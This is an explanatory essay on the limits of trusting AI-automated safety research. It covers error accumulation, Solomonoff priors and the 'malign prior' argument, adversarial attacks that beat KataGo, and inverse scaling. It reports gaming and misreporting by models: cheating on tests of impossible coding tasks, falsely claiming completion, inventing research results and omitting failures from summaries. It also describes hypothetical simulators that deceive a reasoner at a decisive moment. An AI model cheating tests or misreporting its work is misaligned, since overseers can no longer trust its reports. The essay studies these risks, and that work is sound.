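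Finance has seen failures of this kind. A commenter on the summary that Bowkis and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong describes how analysts priced bundles of loans before the 2008 crash. The analysts used data from years when house prices had only risen to estimate how often borrowers would default together. Each model was reasonable on its own terms, but the combined position was catastrophically wrong once prices fell. The commenter doubts that better methods of combining the evidence would have helped, because nobody inside the system had an incentive to question how it framed the problem.

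The volume of research makes these overlaps harder to find. A careful reader can work through an assessment based on 20 papers, but agents might produce one based on 20,000. Even at a constant error rate, more research means more errors, and reviewers under pressure to keep up will probably catch a smaller share of them. A laboratory could ask an agent to select the few papers that matter most, so that people could read them all, but they would be relying on the agent's judgement, and deciding what matters is itself a fuzzy task.

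A flaw may also spread from one study to many others. People still design most of the measures of safety that agents try to improve, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually design them too. A subtle flaw in one measure would then affect every later study that tried to improve its score.

### Arguments no human can follow

A solution to the problem of aligning very advanced AI might use concepts that people don't have, or depend on a rule of thumb that a system has learned from vast amounts of data and cannot express as an argument. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people would then have no way to identify any errors in the solution. In the formula above, *c* would be zero, reviewers would accept everything, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong would equal the AI system's error rate.

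Proof-checking programs can remove this difficulty only where a safety argument consists of proofs. An AI system might prove that any model with a certain property never deceives its users, and a proof checker could confirm this. But people would still have to judge whether a real model has that property, and whether the formal definition of deception covers what they care about.

### Why trial and error may come too late

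Physicists gave up the luminiferous aether because they could test what the theory implied, and a failed test harmed nobody. They could repeat Michelson and Morley's measurement, argue about it and try new theories, so reviewers didn't have to be right the first time.

Bowkis and colleagues think that safety research lacks this protection. If an assessment is too optimistic, a laboratory may release the system, and even use it to help assess its successor, before anyone finds the mistake. People might be unable to tell whether the research is mostly right or mostly wrong. They conclude that agents must learn to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably before anyone depends on the results. Human approval alone can't teach agents this, because people can approve wrong answers.

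Researchers can try their methods on weaker models first, so the contrast with physics is only partial. This works fairly well today because these models often reveal their intentions in their written reasoning or misbehave in obvious ways, but more capable models may do neither.

### Cheating on impossible tasks

Bowkis and colleagues cite results from impossible tasks as evidence that errors get worse on hard tasks. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29 per cent of samples.

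The second figure comes from a test by the evaluation company Apollo Research, and OpenAI's report on the model, *GPT-5.5*, confirms it. Two earlier OpenAI models lied less often on the same test, GPT-5.4 in 7 per cent of samples and GPT-5.3 Codex in 10 per cent. GPT-5.5 showed no deceptive behaviour on Apollo's other tests of covert action. The 45 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7, and two commentaries also give it. One of these, *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, notes that the model cheated less than its predecessors when told not to. The other, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, puts the rate with such an instruction at 12.5 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6.

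These figures measure misreporting, not sincere error. A model that claims to have finished a program it couldn't finish is probably not mistaken about the program, and an instruction not to cheat probably wouldn't correct a false belief. The figures are still relevant as evidence that models sometimes make their work look successful when they can't succeed. But the testers knew that every claim of success on these tasks was false, and reviewers of fuzzy research don't have that knowledge about the claims they review.

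Another Anthropic test comes closer to measuring sincere error. The company wrote small programs with misleading parts, such as a function that silently limits the size of a number passed to it, and asked models what value would result. A model that guessed from the names in the code instead of tracing it gave a wrong answer and might well have believed it. Opus 4.7 made this mistake on 25 per cent of the problems and Opus 4.8 on none.

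### Whether AI research would really be worse

Every fault on the list also occurs in human research, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. People write for reviewers, copy each other's assumptions and publish more than anyone can read. The argument therefore holds only if reviewers miss enough additional errors in AI work to outweigh any gain in accuracy. The five reasons make this plausible, but they don't establish how many more errors reviewers would miss. Researchers could test this directly by giving reviewers human and AI research with known errors and comparing how many they catch in each.

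Carlsmith is more hopeful about experimental safety research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he observes that much of it looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. He still thinks it may be harder to evaluate than other science, and that some kinds of safety research are harder still. A verification engineer who commented on the summary by Bowkis and colleagues points out that engineers who test machines such as self-driving cars can list the situations that matter, measure how many they have tried, and keep looking for ones they forgot. The same approach would make part of a vague overall judgement measurable. The commenter concedes that it would not solve the problem of overlapping evidence, or help with a system that behaves differently when it knows it is being tested.

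Another commenter thinks the paper overstates the risk of false confidence. The commenter argues that people who know AI research contains hidden errors will trust it less, so millions of AI-written papers might change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. The main harm would then be wasted effort. This argument is persuasive when people roughly know the error rate. Someone who knew that 8.2 per cent of the accepted answers in the table were wrong could allow for it. But the reviewers in that example see only that they rejected 2 of the AI system's answers and 16 of the human ones, and could easily conclude that the system is far more reliable than people.

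Developers can also train some errors away. In one of Anthropic's tests, models summarised coding sessions in which something had gone wrong, such as a requested feature being missing. Opus 4.8 left out the important failures 3.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27.6 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and generally more capable model. Anthropic describes these tests as simple, and much shorter than the sessions in which such failures are most likely. Newer models do not always improve, however. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* reports that the model went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did in tests on coding tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 of OpenAI employees' coding tasks. OpenAI's examples included inventing research results.

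AI agents can help fix misbehaviour in language models, and in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) they reduced ten kinds of it. But a benchmark or an automated audit could measure each kind, so the agents could tell whether a fix had worked. According to the paper, the results may not carry over to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise.

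## Could a perfect reasoner remain mistaken forever?

Human reviewers run out of time, and training can reward the wrong thing. A reasoner with unlimited computing power and faultless logic would have neither problem, but it would still have to start somewhere. Its *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees any evidence. Evidence changes those probabilities according to Bayes' rule, which for two hypotheses A and B and evidence E is

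$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}.$$

The odds on a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a reasoner starts at 99 to 1 against a true hypothesis, and each observation is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true. Seven observations are enough to overcome the bad start and make the hypothesis more likely than not, and after 20 the odds are more than 10,000 to 1 in its favour.

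But if A and B predict exactly the same observations, the last fraction is always 1 and the odds never change. A reasoner that starts 99 to 1 in favour of the A-theory of time, on which the present moves, will keep those odds however much it observes. Another reasoner that starts 99 to 1 in favour of the B-theory will stay there too. If one of the theories is true, one of the reasoners is 99 per cent sure of a falsehood, even though it has handled all its evidence perfectly.

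More intelligence may reveal that one theory contradicts itself, or that the two theories make different predictions after all. But a perfect reasoner has already worked out everything that follows from each theory, so any remaining preference between them comes from its starting odds, including odds that rest on philosophical assumptions such as how far to trust intuition.

Even so, the reasoner won't necessarily be wrong. Its prior may happen to favour the truth, or it may assign equal odds and suspend judgement forever. But if the prior is bad, nothing later will correct it, so a great deal depends on whether there is a good prior to start from.

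### A truth with no chance

A reasoner that gives a true hypothesis a probability of zero can't recover, even if the evidence is overwhelming, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) uses an example about ravens to show that this can easily happen by accident.

Suppose a reasoner has no idea what fraction of ravens are black, and treats every fraction between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It then gives the hypothesis that all ravens are black a probability of zero, because that hypothesis is one point among infinitely many. After seeing *n* ravens, all of them black, the reasoner gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next one will be black. After 1,000 ravens that is 99.9 per cent, an excellent forecast. Yet the reasoner still gives zero probability to the hypothesis that every raven is black, and will do so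 however many black ravens it sees. Anyone who judged it by its forecasts would notice hardly anything wrong.

The remedy is to reserve some probability for the special case, but somebody has to think of that case first. If the reasoner starts with a 50 per cent probability that all ravens are black and spreads the rest evenly over the other possible fractions of black ravens, it will be 99.9 per cent sure that all ravens are black after seeing 1,000 ravens, all black.

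### Giving every pattern a chance

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives some weight to every pattern a computer could produce. *Solomonoff induction*, the prediction method based on it, treats each hypothesis as a computer program that prints a stream of ones and zeros. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. The reasoner discards every program whose output contradicts the data so far, and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the rest. After 01010101, a program that repeats "01" forever has a lot of weight because it is short, while longer programs that print the same eight bits and then do something else have little.

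This method limits how many mistakes the reasoner can make. Suppose a 1,000-bit program produces the data. Each time the weighted vote picks the wrong bit, the reasoner throws out the programs that were wrong, which hold at least half of the remaining weight. It never throws out the true program, which has a weight of 2<sup>−1,000</sup>. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so it can halve at most 1,000 times, and the reasoner will make at most 1,000 wrong guesses even if it goes on guessing forever. Hutter gives a more general version that also covers random processes, such as rolls of a loaded die. If *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the process, the reasoner's total expected error over all time is at most *K* ln 2.

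The guarantee covers only predictions that later data confirm or refute. If no data ever settle a question, the reasoner never discards a program for getting it wrong. Two programs that print the same data keep their relative weights forever, so a theory that needs ten more bits than its rival stays 1,024 times less probable whether or not it is true. Solomonoff induction in effect settles such questions by simplicity alone. The guarantee is no evidence for this rule, because the reasoner would make just as few wrong guesses if the more complicated theory were always the true one. The rule may still be sensible, and most people would reject the idea that the universe began five minutes ago on similar grounds.

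The guarantee also doesn't specify when the mistakes will happen. Hutter points out that it doesn't ensure the next prediction will be right, and one of the 1,000 wrong guesses could be the one that matters most. Oddly, after a long run of sunrises, Solomonoff induction gives a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 2<sup>20</sup>, nearly 2,900 years in, than on an ordinary day around that time, because 2<sup>20</sup> is easier to specify.

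Simplicity depends on the programming language too. In most languages, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. Someone could design a language in which the switching program is shorter, and a reasoner that used this language would expect the switch. The usual reply, which Neth (2022) considers in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, is that all versions of the prior almost certainly converge on the same predictions after enough data.

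Neth argues that this reply is not available for any system that people could build. No algorithm can compute Solomonoff's weights exactly, so a real system would have to use an approximation, and every approximation that a computer can run gives zero probability to some pattern that a computer could produce. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the proof in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one the predictor considers more likely. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, but the predictor never does better than chance on it. Two approximations may rule out different sequences in this way, and then shared evidence is not guaranteed to bring them together and might even drive them towards complete disagreement.

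Putnam's sequence is contrived, since few natural processes are likely to work against one particular predictor. But an opponent with a copy of the predictor could easily do so.

### Beliefs that prevent their own test

Even a mistake that is easy to test can last forever if the reasoner never runs the test. AIXI is Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which uses a prior like Solomonoff's to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that an unlucky choice of programming language for the prior can make AIXI stick to almost any routine, however poor.

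The proof starts with any routine that a computer could follow, and with rewards between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter construct a prior that puts most of its weight on a world that looks normal as long as the agent follows the routine. If the agent ever departs from the routine, it receives zero reward forever, which they call going to hell. An agent that follows the routine sees what it would see in a normal world, so the probability it assigns to the hell world never falls.

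The size of the threat depends on a threshold that Leike and Hutter can set as low as they like. With a threshold of 0.01, the agent remains 99 per cent sure that it lives in the hell world. It therefore expects a reward of at most 0.0099 from departing from the routine, even if a normal world would give the maximum reward. As long as the agent expects more than 0.01 from the routine, it will follow the routine.

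In one of their examples, an agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. Its routine gets only every third bit right, so it earns a third of a point per bit, when it could earn half a point on average by tossing a coin. It learns to predict the routine's rewards accurately, and is wrong only about what would happen if it did something else. An agent that cared only about its next reward would not get stuck this way, because a threat about the distant future would not deter it.

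Leike and Hutter consider such programming languages unnatural, but report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Their theorem proves that bad priors exist but doesn't show how common they are. One remedy is to make the agent explore by trying actions that seem worse given its current beliefs. But to be sure of correcting its prior, the agent must sometimes do things it has good reason to think are extremely harmful or dangerous. If it was right about the danger, it may be unable to recover.

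### Simulators inside the prior

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's prior could go badly wrong even if nobody had chosen a strange language. He suggested that some short programs contain intelligent beings who want to influence whoever is using the prior, and he therefore called the prior "malign". Mark Xu explains the argument in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

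Suppose a reasoner uses Solomonoff's prior to predict what a certain camera will record. One suitable program simulates our universe from its beginning and prints what the camera sees. The program must contain the laws of physics, the starting conditions and enough information to pick out that camera. It may still take fewer bits than a description of a single room, and its long running time doesn't reduce its weight in the prior.

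Another program simulates a different universe, where life evolves and eventually builds enormous computers. Such a universe might not take many bits to specify. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules, which programmers have written in between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. He guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe that produces intelligent life. Its inhabitants might work out that people in other universes use Solomonoff's prior to make decisions. They could then simulate those people's surroundings and write the results somewhere in their own universe where a short program would read them.

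The two programs locate the camera in different ways. The program that simulates only our universe needs extra bits to specify the camera's location, because the prior doesn't favour cameras over the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. In the other program, the simulators want to influence important decisions, so they look for cameras that decision-makers rely on. Their search adds nothing to the program's length, because it happens as a result of running their universe. If their program were 20 bits shorter overall, it would start with about a million times as much weight as the first.

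Xu thinks the simulators might have a further advantage because they could ignore unimportant decisions and everyone whose version of the prior gives their own universe little weight. He guesses that concentrating their effort this way would multiply their influence by a billion or more, but says he is unsure of the numbers.

For years the simulators would reproduce the camera's recordings faithfully. Both programs would make the same predictions, so no data from those years could change the odds between them. Then, when the reasoner's users had to make a decisive choice, such as which powerful program to run next, the simulators would alter their output to push the choice toward the outcome they wanted. The deceived reasoner would sincerely believe its mistaken predictions, which would follow correctly from its prior.

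### Whether the argument holds

The guarantee on total error restricts what the simulators can do. If one bit of a program's output contradicts the camera's real recording, the reasoner permanently discards the program. Programs that keep interfering will therefore lose their influence, and a reasoner that has seen enough data should be left with accurate programs.

Still, the simulators could wait for the right moment to make false predictions. A commenter on the 2025 post *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* points out that a program with goals can do this while keeping its average error very low. It could also make false predictions only about options that the reasoner is unlikely to choose, so nobody would test them. If the decisive choice can't be reversed, discovering the error afterwards doesn't help the reasoner much.

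The post itself comes from a former sceptic of the argument, who lists what would have to be true for it to work:

- The simulators' universe is simple, and intelligent life arises there fairly early, because a program may need many bits to specify a very late time.
- Its inhabitants care a great deal about influencing other universes and have vast computing power to spend on it.
- They can coordinate with any rival simulators who want something different.
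- Our own universe is something a computer could simulate, and preferably a simple one.
- The reasoner can work out enough about the simulators for their plan to affect its predictions.

Xu's partial answer is that rival simulators' efforts needn't cancel out, because weight falls so quickly with program length that the simplest universe of simulators might have most of the influence over any given decision. The former sceptic is still doubtful, because even if every condition holds, the simulators don't start with a drastic advantage over other explanations, and they lose probability as time passes. Only a few moments are easy to specify in a short program, so a reasoner that sees many of them pass without interference should gradually stop expecting any, though this could take many years.

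The post's writer was once sceptical of the argument because they thought that if an ideal method of reasoning gave weight to the possibility of simulators, people should too, and there would be no error to explain. The post takes the argument more seriously because Solomonoff induction doesn't take into account, as people do, that anyone who reasons about the universe is part of it. People are therefore not surprised that their data come from a brain or a camera. Solomonoff induction treats the camera as an arbitrary location that needs explaining, and simulators provide a simple explanation. The post compares this to someone who reasons that they were much more likely to be a rock than a thinking being, and concludes that a thinking God must have made them. It ends by guessing that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

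In a long review beneath Xu's post, one commenter argues that any sufficiently powerful reasoner, not just Solomonoff induction, is at risk if it prefers simple explanations and judges hypotheses only by how well they account for its own observations. Another commenter replies that they find it hard to imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in any argument of this kind, because they would also doubt whether such arguments should guide them at all. A reasoner with similar doubts would be harder to manipulate, but its prior would have to include those doubts from the start.

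The malign prior argument is weak as a prediction about real AI systems. It depends on many uncertain steps, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* concedes that the prior may be too hard to compute for the problem to matter in the real world. The argument is more useful as a warning about track records. Even if no simulators existed, a long run of correct predictions couldn't show whether a hypothesis is reliable or will fail at the worst possible moment.

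### Why a reasoner cannot certify itself

Two theorems show that a perfect reasoner limited to formal proofs could not prove that its own rules never lead to false conclusions. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it can do basic arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. In 1955 Martin Löb proved a stronger result. Suppose such a system can prove, for some statement P, that *if* the system proves P then P is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove P itself. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

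These theorems don't imply that the system has made any mistakes, or that it can't find particular ones. A separate program can still check each proof line by line, and a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is consistent, although someone then has to trust the stronger system. Human mathematicians face the same limits whenever they work within fixed axioms. The theorems don't directly apply to judgements that aren't proofs, which include most of science and philosophy.

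A system's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence that it is consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. A consistent system can also contain false axioms. If ordinary arithmetic is consistent, adding the axiom "ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent" produces another consistent system. The new axiom is false, but a reasoner that accepted it could prove theorems forever without reaching a contradiction.

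## Do systems that outperform humans have blind spots?

Working AI systems can also reason skilfully from a mistaken assessment without detecting the error. The best-documented example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The program KataGo normally plays Go far better than people do. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games, though human amateurs can beat that program.

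### The rings that KataGo misjudged

KataGo uses a neural network that takes in a position, suggests plausible moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. The program then searches by playing out the suggested moves, applying the network to the resulting positions and revising its estimates. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator explains that it trains by playing against itself. Search makes the program stronger than the network alone, so the network can improve by learning to predict the moves that search selects.

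Wang and colleagues trained their attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo and let it run KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game, but this worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which it then captured. Training this second attacker took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

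In a typical loss of this kind, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture, too late to save the ring.

Deeper search reduced KataGo's losses but did not prevent them. When it examined about 4,000 positions per move, which already makes it much stronger than the best humans, it lost 97 per cent of games. At 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. This is probably partly because the number of positions to examine grows so quickly with each extra move ahead. If each side had only two plausible moves at every turn, examining 4,000 positions would let KataGo look about 11 moves ahead, and 10 million only about 22. If the search stops well short of the capture, it ends in positions that the network also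 misjudges, so it mostly repeats the original mistake.

Nobody is entirely sure why the network misjudges rings. Wu thinks it has learned rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. For example, a group is safe if it encloses two "eyes", empty points that the opponent can't fill. Some apparent eyes are false, and players can usually identify these by checking the four points diagonally next to the eye. If the opponent controls at least two, the eye is probably false. But when a group loops back on itself, an eye can fail this test and still be real. People sometimes get this wrong too, but Wu says they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

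Other superhuman Go programs shared the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. People did much better with the same idea. One member of the research team, an expert Go player, studied records of the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players used ring attacks to beat several more programs.

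By comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. According to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he won the deciding game by avoiding fights and playing for secure territory. The two results involved different versions of KataGo, and in Shin's match it had only 20 seconds per move. Still, knowing about one blind spot seems to have helped more against KataGo than being the world's top-ranked player.

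Strong Go programs have misjudged other things besides rings. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, a pattern that beginners learn. In a famous problem from an early eighteenth-century Japanese collection, one side can capture a huge group immediately but will lose if it does so too soon. Earlier programs failed at this problem almost completely, according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*. After Wu trained KataGo on that one position for a week, it began to find strong moves that he had not seen in human analyses. Training can therefore repair a known weakness, at least partly.

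### Repairs and new attacks

Wu tried this remedy on the rings. In December 2022, he began starting a small fraction of KataGo's practice games from ring positions, and KataGo soon won nearly every game against the original attacker. But new attackers, trained against the improved versions, found new ways to win. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested KataGo's own repairs and two more ambitious ones.

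| Version under attack | Defence | Positions examined per move | Games lost to a new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | more practice, including newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Experimental version | nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Newly built program | a different kind of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

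All the attackers in the table used rings, which differed in size or in the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human defender. Another attacker used an unrelated trick. It induced the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, then used a rule against repeating an earlier position to stop KataGo from recapturing. It won 91 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but did worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

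The last row of the table rules out the explanation that the weakness comes from the convolutional network KataGo used at the time. Each layer of a convolutional network mainly combines information from neighbouring points on the board, and Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a strong program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and found the same weakness.

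They think self-play is a more likely cause. A program that practises only against itself meets an opponent that shares its misjudgements. If neither side recognises that a ring is in danger, neither will try to capture it, so the practice games will rarely reveal the mistake, and millions more of them may not help much.

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* reports that the attacker that beat the December 2023 version in 65 per cent of games won only 27 per cent when KataGo examined 16 times as many positions. One attacker beat the version that had gone through nine rounds of repair in 81 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. Wang and colleagues thought that with far more training of this kind, finding a winning attack might take too many resources to be practical.

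In the interview, which Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because stones can interact in too many ways for anyone to supply examples of them all. KataGo has since gained transformer networks that misread complicated fights less often, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. But previous versions also improved at normal games, so this improvement doesn't show that the underlying problem is solved.

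*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* distinguishes two possibilities. KataGo might nearly have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that training could remove, or it might have so many misjudgements that a new attacker could always find another. The evidence so far points to something in between. Most of the reliable attacks belong to one family, which suggests the weakness is fairly narrow, but several years of repairs have not stopped even those attacks.

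### Finding a blind spot without a referee

The rules of Go settle who has won, so the attacking programs could try strange moves, learn which ones worked and build on them. KataGo's own estimates would have discouraged anyone from looking for the weakness, since they showed it winning comfortably. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo to analyse their games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

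Capturing a ring of stones exposes a Go program's blind spot, but nothing comparable exposes a wrong answer to an uncheckable question. Suppose an AI system has a false rule of thumb about personal identity that works in familiar cases and fails in unfamiliar ones. A critic could ask it about thousands of strange cases, but no final score would show which answers were wrong. People might notice an answer that contradicted something obvious to them, just as an amateur Go player can see that a ring is in danger, but only if they understood the case themselves.

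However, the Go results give little evidence of how often a blind spot causes trouble when nobody is trying to exploit it. Rings are rare in ordinary games. If one position in 1,000 contained a ring and KataGo misjudged every one, a player who always followed its advice would still do far better than one who never did. Rare errors become common only when something steers a system towards them. An opponent does this in Go, and training on human approval could do it by rewarding answers whose errors people miss. Even without an opponent, hard philosophical questions may lead a system into unfamiliar cases, because philosophers often test principles on cases far from ordinary life.

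### Strange intelligence

If strength at Go isn't a single scale, KataGo can be superhuman even though an amateur can avoid its worst mistakes. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, but the attacker beats KataGo.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that general intelligence can be measured on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and any weighting that produced one overall score would be arbitrary. They call an intelligence "strange" to the extent that it differs from human intelligence. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, sometimes within the same subject, because the systems' origins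 and internal workings are very different from those of people.

An absurd error is therefore weak evidence that a system is unintelligent. People see movement in still pictures and judge equal lines to be unequal, and a mind immune to these illusions might find such mistakes ridiculous. By the same argument, an excellent result on one kind of test doesn't show that a system is good at other things, so a strong record in mathematics or Go would provide little assurance about ethics.

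This argument is more convincing about where errors will occur than about how many there will be. Even if no single score captures intelligence perfectly, different abilities may still improve together, and the argument includes no measurement of how closely they do so in AI systems. Strange errors can also help with oversight, because if people and AI systems fail on different questions, each can sometimes correct the other. After KataGo found new moves in the old Japanese problem, people used it to test their own ideas, and Wu thinks that for a while the combination was slightly better than either alone.

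### Intelligence and bias in people

Research on people also suggests that intelligent people don't automatically notice their own errors. Psychologists call the tendency to think other people are more biased than oneself the *bias blind spot*. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) described several well-known biases to participants and asked how susceptible they and other people were to each. Participants with higher cognitive ability had blind spots as large as everyone else's, and if anything slightly larger.

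More able people avoid some biases better, so part of their confidence may be justified. But West and colleagues found that participants without a bias blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves. Irene Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) developed a separate questionnaire for the blind spot and again found it largely distinct from intelligence.

A more alarming claim is that skilled reasoners are especially good at defending what they already believe. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) with about 1,100 American adults, some of whom saw made-up results from a skin cream trial.

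| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column. The percentages show that patients did better without the cream, even though more of those who used it got better (223, compared with 107). People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice this. Other participants saw the same kind of table with labels about gun control and crime. They were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. The difference in success rate was about 45 percentage points among people who were good with numbers and about 25 points among those who were less good with them.

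This last result has not held up well. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans, which makes it doubtful that intelligence makes people more biased. There is better evidence that intelligence doesn't remove the bias blind spot. Neither finding transfers directly to AI systems, which may have quite different motives or none.

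### Language models that got worse as they grew

Larger language models were once less truthful than smaller ones on some questions. *TruthfulQA* (2021), by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, tested models on 817 questions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model was truthful on 58 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for people. In one family of models, the largest was 17 percentage points less truthful than one about a fiftieth of its size.

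Those models had learned to predict human writing. People often write that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, so a better predictor was more likely to repeat the claim. Developers then began training models to give helpful and accurate answers, and in 2022 OpenAI reported that its first widely used models of this kind gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as their predecessor. The old pattern is now mostly of historical interest. But Lin and colleagues could write questions only about misconceptions that somebody had already corrected. If nearly everyone shares a mistake, a model may learn it from their writing, and no test author would know to include it.

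In 2022 researchers held a contest to find more tasks on which larger models did worse. Ian McKenzie and colleagues (2023) describe the 11 winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling*. In one, a model has to end a famous saying with an unusual word. Told to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", larger models were more likely to write "fonder", because they had memorized the saying better. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) tried the tasks on models trained with five times as much computation. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks, and on six others it fell at first and then recovered.

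Letting a model reason for longer can make its answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Aryo Pradipta Gema, Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, and added an irrelevant remark about probabilities. The answer is two, but some models became more likely to get it wrong as they reasoned longer, because they tried to use the remark. When models had to predict students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning sometimes led them to rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on less useful facts such as hours of sleep. Showing them some worked examples largely fixed this. The researchers chose the tasks to reveal such failures, and the models date from 2025, so the results don't show that longer reasoning usually hurts.

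Most evidence suggests that more capable systems have fewer blind spots. Across a wide range of tests, newer and larger models make fewer errors, and developers have often fixed weaknesses soon after somebody measured them. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 no longer made its predecessor's mistakes on Anthropic's misleading programs. This is good evidence that greater capability removes most errors on questions people can check, but weaker evidence about questions they can't check, because developers can't measure those errors or train against them.

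Hägele and colleagues found that the random share of models' remaining errors grows as they reason for longer. This is encouraging, although others dispute how the share was measured. But systematic errors can persist even as the random share grows. Suppose a better model's systematic error falls from 10 to 2 points while its random error falls from 10 to 6. The random share rises from 50 to 75 per cent, but repeating the question still wouldn't remove the 2 points of systematic error.

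Those 2 points might also all come from one subject. KataGo's mistakes with rings were concentrated in this way, and its results in ordinary games gave almost no sign of them.

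## When several AI systems agree, how much does that prove?

A player who doubted KataGo's evaluation of a ring of stones could have checked it with another strong Go program, such as Leela Zero, and might have received the same wrong answer. People who can't check an AI system's answer often consult another system. Agreement between the two is evidence that the answer is right only to the extent that they tend to make different mistakes.

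The best-known argument for trusting agreement is the *jury theorem*, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent. The majority's chance of being right then rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time in a group of 3, 90 per cent in a group of 9, and almost always in a group of 101.

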